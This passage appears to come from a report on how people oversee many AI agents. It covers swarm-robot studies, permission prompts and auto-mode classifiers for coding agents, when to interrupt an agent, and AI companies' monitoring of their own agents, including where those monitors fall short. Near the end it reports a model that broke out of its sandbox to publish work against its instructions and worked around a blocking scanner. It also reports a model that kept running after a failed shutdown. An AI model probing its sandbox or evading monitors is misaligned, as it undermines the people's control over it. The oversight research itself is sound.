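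This is difficult partly because a change of formation is hard to read. Sycara points out that people recognise a group by its common movement, and robots that are changing formation move in many directions at once. Nagavalli and colleagues found that people timed their commands better with displays that showed the quantities on which the robots were converging. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), people who saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it predicted its future as accurately as people who saw all the robots. People who saw only a few leader robots did worse.

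Software could also do part of the planning, but people may not use it. Li and colleagues had 21 people plan routes for ten simulated robots by listing behaviours, such as flocking north or gathering together, and how long each should last. Eleven of them could enter only the durations and let an algorithm choose the best behaviours to fit. They did so for only about 25% of their plans, and as a group their routes were no shorter than those of the other ten. The algorithm took up to eight seconds to answer and sometimes led the robots to a dead end behind an obstacle. It also left the timing to the user, which people in the 2015 experiment got wrong. An algorithm in *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (Nagavalli, 2017) chooses the durations as well.

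### How strongly to steer

An overseer can also disturb a swarm by intervening too much. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) tested this with 100 simulated robots that choose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. Robots leave a central hub to explore, then return to advertise the sites they found, and other robots go to inspect those sites. When enough robots are inspecting one site, they start to signal, and the choice is final once every robot at the hub is signalling.

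In three environments that Ashcraft and colleagues made deliberately difficult, the robots alone chose the best site in 34% of 300 simulations. That is the baseline for the 36 people who then tried to help. Each participant had about 16 minutes per trial and could place beacons on a map to attract robots. A third of the participants could have eight beacons active at a time, and another third could have only one. The last third had one beacon and a limiter, a program that let only a few robots answer a beacon until others had returned from that direction. Everyone did one trial with an accurate map, one with a map that left out the best site, and one in which most or all of the quality ratings were wrong.

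| Best site chosen, out of 12 trials | Accurate map | Best site missing | Ratings wrong | Total of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| One beacon and limiter | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

People improved on the baseline in every row. But with an accurate map, people with eight beacons did worse than people with one, and in four of their six failures the robots did not decide in time. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people sometimes prevented a decision by placing beacons repeatedly. Someone who knew the right site could have pointed the robots to it and then let them finish.

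Among people with a misleading map, those with eight beacons did best, because they used the extra ones to explore and check the map. The best amount of steering depended on the quality of the operator's information, and this interaction was statistically significant. The number of beacons had no significant effect by itself, and with only 12 trials in each combination, even the gap between 6 and 11 could be due to chance.

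The limiter shows the risk of testing such tools without people. Ashcraft and colleagues first tested it with two simulated operators, one that relied only on the map and another that updated its beliefs from the robots' reports, and it gave the best overall results with both. With people it came last, partly because it left them too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites.

*Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) reports that simple autonomous swarms outperformed human operators in open terrain, but the operators adapted better when there were obstacles. An operator is most useful where the surroundings differ from those the designers wrote the rules for.

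### When the number of robots changes

The overseer's state also changes from moment to moment. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which participants watched seven-second clips of drones flying in a flock. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones changed by at most two from one clip to the next in the first study, which had 16 participants, and by up to 16 in the second, which had 18.

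After a small increase in the number of drones, people rated their workload as equal to or lower than when they had watched that number twice in a row. After a small decrease, they rated it as equal or higher, as if some of the effort from the larger group had carried over. Small changes made little difference to accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the carry-over disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

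An overseer can tentatively conclude that it is better to add agents a few at a time than all at once, and that pausing two agents out of twenty may bring less relief than expected, at least at first. Hunt and colleagues also suggest deliberately making a large change to clear the carry-over. That seems premature because their participants watched without giving commands, and effects that last from one seven-second clip to the next may not matter over a day of reviews.

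### When not to wait

The calculated wait can give a worse result than switching at once if the overseer is wrong about where the group is heading. Suppose the group that starts at 10 is moving towards 6, but the overseer believes it is moving towards 1. Waiting for 3.6 time units then leads to a total of 24.1, which is worse than switching immediately. The best wait would be 1.0, and it would save less than half a time unit. A timing error can even change where a swarm ends up. In doctoral work described by Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli shifted the point on which a swarm agreed by changing only when some of its robots updated their averages.

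When reliable equations aren't available, Hussein and colleagues suggest estimating whether a swarm is ready from the time since the last command, how closely the robots keep together, and how accurately they follow their heading. These signs show whether the swarm has settled, but the overseer has to judge separately whether its present course leads anywhere near the new goal.

The calculation also assumes that the goal will stay where it is. If the overseer waits for 3.6 time units and then learns that the group should go back to 10, the group will be at 1.25. If the overseer had given the slow command at the start, the group would be at 4.9, closer to 10.

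Irreversible harm is the most serious problem, because travel time does not measure it. If half of the robots drive into a pit during the wait and the rest arrive sooner, waiting will look better to an overseer who counts only the survivors' arrival time. Commands can also destroy robots. Ashcraft and colleagues simulated an operator who kept calling robots to a good site, unaware that it was surrounded by traps. With weak beacons, which attracted only robots already exploring nearby, the traps destroyed at most 21% of the robots. With stronger beacons, which also drew robots out of the hub, they destroyed at least 80%. When either waiting or acting could destroy something, the overseer should first look for a pause that prevents both losses.

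An overseer has no equation to predict how a population of language-model agents will behave, but can still ask whether the old instruction is bringing the agents closer to the new goal. Suppose the billing agents are halfway through converting every date to one format when the overseer decides that the dates also need time zones. It may be quicker to let them finish, since one short program can then add the zones to uniform dates. A new instruction now would leave three kinds of date in the files. Waiting makes the result worse for the agents that treat cents as dollars, because every hour of work under the wrong note takes them further from correct prices.

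## Coding agents: approving actions and choosing when to interrupt

The operator of a swarm decides when to send each command. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, often determines when a person steps in. Before it runs a command or accesses something outside its project, it shows a *permission prompt* and waits for the person to approve or reject the action. The person can also interrupt at any other time, but has to notice the problem without a prompt. Most research on approving actions and choosing when to interrupt concerns one person working with one or a few agents. An overseer with 100 agents would face the same difficulties with many more prompts.

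### What people catch when they approve each action

A permission prompt appears before the agent acts, so it can prevent harm that can't be undone, if the person reads it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested whether people read these prompts. In August 2026, it made *auto mode* the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous) decides instead of the user.

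Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester clicked. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

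Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of the table follows from those counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught just 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed. They caught 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

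Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the cry-wolf effect, since nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If testers who click through quickly are also more likely to reach 50 prompts, the cry-wolf effect explains only part of the decline.

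Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk. The classifier may also do worse outside the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

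The company's evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Its researchers took sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live customer database, for example, has more reason to keep manual approval and more opportunity to cause serious harm, so this gap could appear even if both modes were equally safe.

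People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Judging by the study's counts, participants who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the seven, and an automatic reviewer blocked roughly 54%, a difference well within the margin of error.

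The share of bad actions probably explains much of the contrast with Anthropic's 13.6%. A person who finds something wrong with seven out of 18 requests has more reason to keep reading than one who has approved 50 harmless commands. Yan's participants had also just practised on examples of each kind of action, and they had far fewer prompts to review. Only one in a thousand of the billing agents' actions is harmful, so their overseer's situation is much closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

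A third group in the same study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but people did not answer the remaining prompts more carefully.

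### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for single actions as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't establish that. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99%. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence, because the right answer is known in advance. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

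Still, a plan gives the reader more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval screens of different products and finds that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Plans and *diffs*, which show a file's changed lines beside the old ones, give the most information. A one-line command can hide nearly everything that matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

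Approving one plan can also replace answering hundreds of prompts. Suppose a billing agent proposes to copy the price table, compare the totals and then delete the original. An overseer who sees the whole plan can ask what happens if the totals differ, which they would probably not think to ask if they saw only the delete command. But the agent may depart from the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and several treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work. An overseer who approves plans therefore needs a separate alert for when the agent departs from them.

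### How habits change with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Blockchain News (2026) reported that by about 750 sessions, users do this more than 40% of the time and interrupt the agent in roughly 9% of turns, up from 5%.

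Experienced users may stop checking every step and watch for signs of trouble instead. Another possible explanation is that someone who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting one, and so has less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to a preference they already had. The interruption rate per turn is also hard to interpret. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of those turns means fewer interruptions per action than before.

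People can interrupt agents more often without having become better at spotting dangerous actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code and checking actions protect against different things, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

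Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These habits are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

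People may approve an agent's action without trusting it. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. If a system learned from such clicks which actions its overseer was happy with, some of what it learned would reflect the overseer's tiredness instead.

### Sending the refusal to the agent

In auto mode, the agent also responds before the person does when the classifier blocks an action. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way, and continues working. It turns to the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

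In the earlier example, the population takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The version of the classifier that missed 17% of dangerous actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones a day. Sending all 48 to the overseer would exceed the budget of 30 reviews. If they go back to the agents instead, each false alarm leads to one retry and usually takes none of the overseer's time.

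The other two harmful actions go ahead without anyone reviewing them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An overseer can prevent some of these misses by stating the limits of an instruction, as in "tidy the price tables, but delete nothing".

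No approval system of this kind would have caught the note about dollars. Auto mode lets an agent edit files within its own project without consulting the classifier, because people can review and reverse such edits later. A person asked to approve the edit would have seen a harmless-looking sentence in a text file. Approval catches actions that look dangerous when the agent proposes them, so an overseer has to find mistaken beliefs by other means.

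### A simulation of a reviewer who tires

If a reviewer's attention fades with every prompt, sending them fewer actions might catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this in a simulation with 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as dangerous. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score. The system escalated actions that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer and ran the rest immediately.

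The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
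|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The figures for actions let through include those that never reached the reviewer. Escalating about two thirds of the actions was still safer than escalating all of them. The best escalation rates in this test don't apply to real work, because two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. If one action in a thousand were harmful, escalating 64% of all actions would exhaust anyone reviewing them.

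Escalating everything does worse in this model only because the reviewer takes actions in the order they arrive. Suppose a reviewer is perfect for two reviews and catches 20% of dangerous actions after that. Four actions arrive, two harmless and then two dangerous. If all four go to the reviewer, the harmless ones use up the two perfect reviews, and the reviewer catches an average of 0.4 dangerous actions. If only the last two go to the reviewer, the reviewer catches both. But a reviewer who could start with the riskiest actions would catch both even with all four in the queue, because the harmless ones would be reviewed last. A user with a single agent waiting for permission has to take its prompts as they come, but an overseer with many agents waiting can often sort their actions by risk first.

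Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption. In the Anthropic experiment, testers' detection rate fell by about 70%, from 17% to 5%, which is roughly comparable to the 80% fall in the simulation. But the simulated reviewer starts at 100% and never drops below 20%, while the real testers were below 20% even when fresh.

At the measured rates, sending fewer prompts still helps, but only a little. If a person catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% in the next 50, they catch 11% overall, assuming dangerous commands are spread evenly. A filter that removes half of the prompts, including those for a tenth of the dangerous commands, raises this to 15%, so most dangerous commands still get through. On these figures, an overseer gains far more from a classifier that can block actions itself, or from prompts that show more than a command, than from fine-tuning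 the number of prompts.

### Three people who could not agree where to interrupt

More developers step in because an agent has strayed from what they asked than because of a dangerous command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they interrupted because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command. An agent can head in the wrong direction over many steps, so the overseer has to decide when to intervene.

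Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three trained annotators to decide when someone should have interrupted a coding agent during a single run. The agent had taken 56 actions to fix a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers, and had struggled for a long stretch in the middle. The annotators worked separately and followed the same written instructions, which said that interventions should be the exception. They marked any action at which someone should have told the agent to pause, to reconsider its approach ("reflect") or to say what was unclear ("clarify").

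| Annotator | Pause | Reflect | Clarify | Actions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

All three never marked the same action, and two of them did so only six times. Annotators A and B agreed on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, which sounds high. But both left most actions alone, and two people who marked that many actions at random would agree on 78%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the pair achieved:

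κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For A and B this is (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is 0.09 for A and C, and −0.18 for B and C, which is worse than chance.

One run and three annotators are too few to establish how much overseers disagree in general. This run also can't show which annotator was right. The agent fixed the bug without help, so none of the marked interventions was necessary for success. Some might have saved time and others might have derailed the work, but finding out would have required rerunning the agent with each one and comparing the results with the original run.

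People agree much more about when to intervene if they have a definite rule. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. Human annotators' judgments matched the rule's results almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.97. "Interrupt if the agent edits a file outside its task" leaves much less room for disagreement than "interrupt if the agent seems stuck", and it covers one of the most common reasons for stepping in. However, a precise rule misses problems that nobody thought to describe.

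### Triggers that never switched off

Modgil also tested whether software could choose when to intervene. A program read each action and updated scores for emotions a human developer might feel in the agent's place, such as frustration and confusion. Three triggers signaled an intervention when certain scores passed a threshold. Across five runs, each trigger fired on 39% to 83% of all actions. The frustration score crossed its threshold between the 12th and 21st action of each run and stayed above it until the end.

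The first version of the paper said this happened because the agents built up frustration faster than it faded and never recovered. An erratum in the second version withdraws that explanation. The part of the program that should have let the scores fade over time never ran, and none of the program's eight rules could record a recovery. Language that suggested recovery appeared at 21 of the 218 steps but could not lower the score. The firing rates are still correct as a record of what the faulty program did, but they are not evidence about whether agents recover.

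The same mistake is easy to make with more ordinary scores. A count of failed tests since the start of the week, for example, can only rise, so an alarm set at 20 failures will eventually sound for every busy agent and never stop. Refinery alarms, by contrast, stop when the measurement returns to a safe level. Before relying on such a monitor, an overseer can replay a run in which an agent got into difficulty and recovered, and check that the alarm stops.

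Language models given the annotators' instructions did not solve the problem. The smallest model never called for an intervention. Larger ones marked up to 32% of actions for a single type of intervention, and one of them marked 6 actions in one trial and 13 in another with identical settings. Accuracy scores mean little when the annotators disagree this much, but a monitor that doubles its alarms from one trial to the next is unreliable whatever the right answer is.

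### When people and models choose to step in

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared when people and language models choose to step in. A small language model played a student and solved problems by writing out its reasoning. A "teacher", either a person or a larger model, read the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message. The comparison with people used 30 brain teasers and included 25 people.

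| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% of cases | 94% of cases |
| Average point at which they did so | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% of cases | 72% of cases |

Another 25 people, and the same models, could read the whole solution before deciding whether and where to interrupt. The models also saw whether the answer was right. They then interrupted none of the correct solutions, while people's behaviour hardly changed. The models had therefore interrupted early partly because they had to judge unfinished solutions. On a larger set of mathematics, debugging and brain-teaser problems, 25.5% of the messages from models that watched the work unfold corrected a wrong answer, and 5.4% made a right answer wrong.

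Teo and colleagues studied help for students, for whom struggling with a problem has value in itself. Nobody needs a billing agent to learn from its mistakes, so there is less reason to wait before stepping in. They also did not calculate the best moment to intervene, and their results don't show whether people were too late or the models too early. Still, a language model monitoring agents may also interrupt a lot of work that would have turned out well. An overseer can check for this by letting some flagged runs continue where a mistake would do little harm, and counting how many succeed.

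Waiting for clear signs of trouble is also risky, because errors tend to start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible only after another two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents almost never acted on it. An overseer who steps in only when the work looks wrong will therefore often find hours of work built on the mistake. All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often agents make early errors and then correct them.

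### What developers look at

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched an agent while it worked. They stepped in on rough cues, such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable. One described giving the agent the right information, seeing it fail to get back on track, and having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. For that developer, intervening meant restarting, which is a reason to intervene early or to divide the work into pieces small enough to discard. Most of the interviewees divided the work. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, and their agents handled small tasks, so people who leave agents running for days may work quite differently.

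The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, when they skimmed the changes or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what such checks miss by giving 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. In one of them, a program that added up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects.

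The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Step reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly all participants did some checking, and the most common reason they missed defects was that their checks were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. To expose the missing refunds, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance was zero. The equivalent check for the billing agents is to compare one converted price with an old invoice. This takes a minute and would reveal the confusion between dollars and cents, whereas running the agents'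 own tests again would not.

Participants usually did not realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing an obvious failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

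Since confidence is such a poor guide, overseers who want to know how much they miss have to measure it. Anthropic's method would work on a small scale. A colleague could occasionally plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, or a known error in a copy of the agents' work, and record whether the overseer catches it. Ten or twenty trials would be too few to give a precise rate, but enough to distinguish an overseer who catches nearly everything from one who catches one in seven.

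## AI companies' monitoring of their own agents

AI companies use their own agents, often running on unreleased models, to write code and run experiments. The agents take too many actions for people to approve each one, so a monitor reads the record of every session, scores how serious any misbehaviour is, and passes a few cases to people. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined both companies' monitoring, though with very different levels of access.

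### From tens of millions of records to 1,000 alerts

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors coding agents inside the company. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. OpenAI said this monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

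IT Brief UK reported that by then the system had run for five months and read tens of millions of records. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, spending one minute on each record would take 500,000 hours, the full working time of almost 600 people for five months. The 1,000 alerts come to six or seven a day, which one person could handle in a little over two hours at 20 minutes each. But if the company promises that someone will be available within half an hour, including on nights and weekends, it needs at least five people working 40 hours a week, even with so few alerts.

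OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring that the company had by October. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, come first, followed by a language model that reviews records, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. Layers save money because the expensive checks run on few records. For example, probes might pass on 10,000 of a million records, the reviewing model 500 of those, and the investigating agent 25. But every layer can drop a harmful record. If each of those three passes on 95% of the harmful records it receives, 14% never reach a person.

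Even with this saving, monitoring takes a lot of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the company's estimate that its expanded system uses about a fifth as much computing as the models it monitors. AI control research studies how to combine monitors and human review so that they would work even against an uncooperative model.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

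We can't tell from a low alert count how many cases a monitor missed. Suppose half of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from tests and the other 500 were real misbehaviour. If the monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour, it missed about 56 cases, but if it catches only 10%, it missed 4,500. The absence of alerts at the highest level doesn't show that there was no scheming either, because a monitor that can't recognise scheming wouldn't report any.

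OpenAI has somewhat better evidence than the count, because the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. However, employees probably report the most obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of reports. If there were only 20, a monitor that misses 14% of such cases would still have about a one-in-20 chance of flagging them all.

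To estimate misses directly, people can read a random sample of the records that the monitor did not flag. The share of harmful records in the sample, multiplied by the number of unflagged records, gives an estimate of the misses, *M*. If *H* is the number of harmful records that the monitor did flag, then

miss rate = *M* / (*H* + *M*).

Suppose reviewers read 30,000 of 30 million unflagged records and find two harmful ones. That is one in 15,000, so *M*, the number of harmful records the monitor missed, is about 2,000. If the monitor also raised 500 correct alerts, it missed about 80% of the harmful records. But because this estimate is based on only two records, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 94%.

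If the reviewers find no harmful records in a sample of *n*, the estimated harmful share is zero, but the upper limit on the true share, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*.

| Unflagged records read, none harmful | Reading time at 5 minutes each | Misses could be as many as | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 250 hours | 30,000 | 98% |
| 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 3,000 | 86% |
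| 300,000 | 25,000 hours | 300 | 38% |

Random reading is therefore good at finding common failures that the monitor misses, but very poor at ruling out rare ones. Reviewers can make better use of their time by reading a larger share of the records that scored just below the alarm threshold, then weighting the results from each score range by the number of records in it. They still need to read some low-scoring records, because the monitor will score a kind of harm it can't detect as harmless. Reviewers will also miss some failures, as the programmers did with the defects hidden in their code, so the estimate of missed failures is more likely to be too low than too high.

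OpenAI's October account includes audits of current internal traffic, as well as tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Measuring detection with simulated attacks takes much less work than with audits, because the testers know where the harmful records are, but it covers only the kinds of harm they thought of.

### Sessions that no monitor reads

All of these estimates leave out sessions whose records never reach the monitor. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked inside OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its monitoring. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, and that METR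 estimated the monitoring covers roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic.

That is well below OpenAI's 99.9%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, since OpenAI's was for coding traffic in March and METR's was for agent traffic up to 21 July. Coverage matters because a monitor that catches 90% of the harm in the traffic it covers will catch about 85% of all harm if it covers 94% of traffic, but only about 68% if it covers 75%. These figures assume that harm is no more common in unmonitored sessions. In March, OpenAI said that the small share of traffic it didn't monitor came mostly from custom and local setups, which may well lack other safeguards too.

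OpenAI told METR that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this claim. In November the company said it monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Anthropic's monitoring has had gaps as well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, mentions agents that ran without monitoring, which staff noticed only because one of them deleted many jobs. It also mentions that Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of the traffic in one part of its systems. At that rate, an agent would have to misbehave in about 350 sessions before the chance of catching even one reached 50%. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most internal use of its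 frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

The employee with the billing agents can look for such gaps without reading code, by comparing the number of sessions on the company's bill for model use with the number the monitor logged as read. If the bill shows 1,000 sessions and the log shows 900, the employee should find the other 100 before trying to improve the monitor.

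### Review after the fact and blocking

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after the agent has acted, from blocking interventions, which can stop an action from taking effect. Blocking interventions include reviews of code changes, classifiers such as the one in auto mode, and *sandboxes*, which are closed computing environments that limit what an agent can reach.

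Review after the fact can still prevent harm if the harm takes long enough to develop. Let *T* be the time from the first detectable sign to the harm. The review comes in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < *T*.

For a deleted table of customer records, *T* is less than a second, so only blocking the deletion can help. For the note about dollars, *T* is most of a day, and an alert after 30 minutes would save nearly all of the work. Publishing a secret has a slow stage and a fast one. The agent may spend an hour looking for a way to publish, and a monitor can catch it during that time, but nobody can recall the secret once it is published.

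Decisions to block have to be automatic for almost all actions, but they need not slow the work much. A classifier that takes two seconds per action would add just over three minutes a day to each of the 100 billing agents' work. However, blocking an action requires judging it before its consequences are visible, and a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look acceptable. Someone who reads the whole record later can see how the steps fit together and what they led to.

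Stopping an agent can take longer than detecting a problem. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model within 15 minutes of it reaching the internet during training, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Even an instant alert would have shortened the incident by only a tenth. OpenAI later built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output also stops if that system breaks down.

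OpenAI announced a rule in August that gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm before the activity must pause, TechSpot reported. The company also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity. If both periods run in full, an agent could continue for an hour. That would be too long to prevent many harms, but the activity must pause even if no one responds to the alert.

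Companies that buy monitoring should check whether it blocks requests or only sends alerts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that, in some configurations, can alert the customer but lets the conversation continue. In others, the service blocks the request, and the customer's own program must then stop taking further actions. An overseer who assumed that every alert also paused the agent could leave a billing agent running all night.

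### Pausing a whole deployment

OpenAI's clearest intervention on a whole population of agents came in the first half of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited group of employees used the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

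In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the contest's instructions and published its method. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

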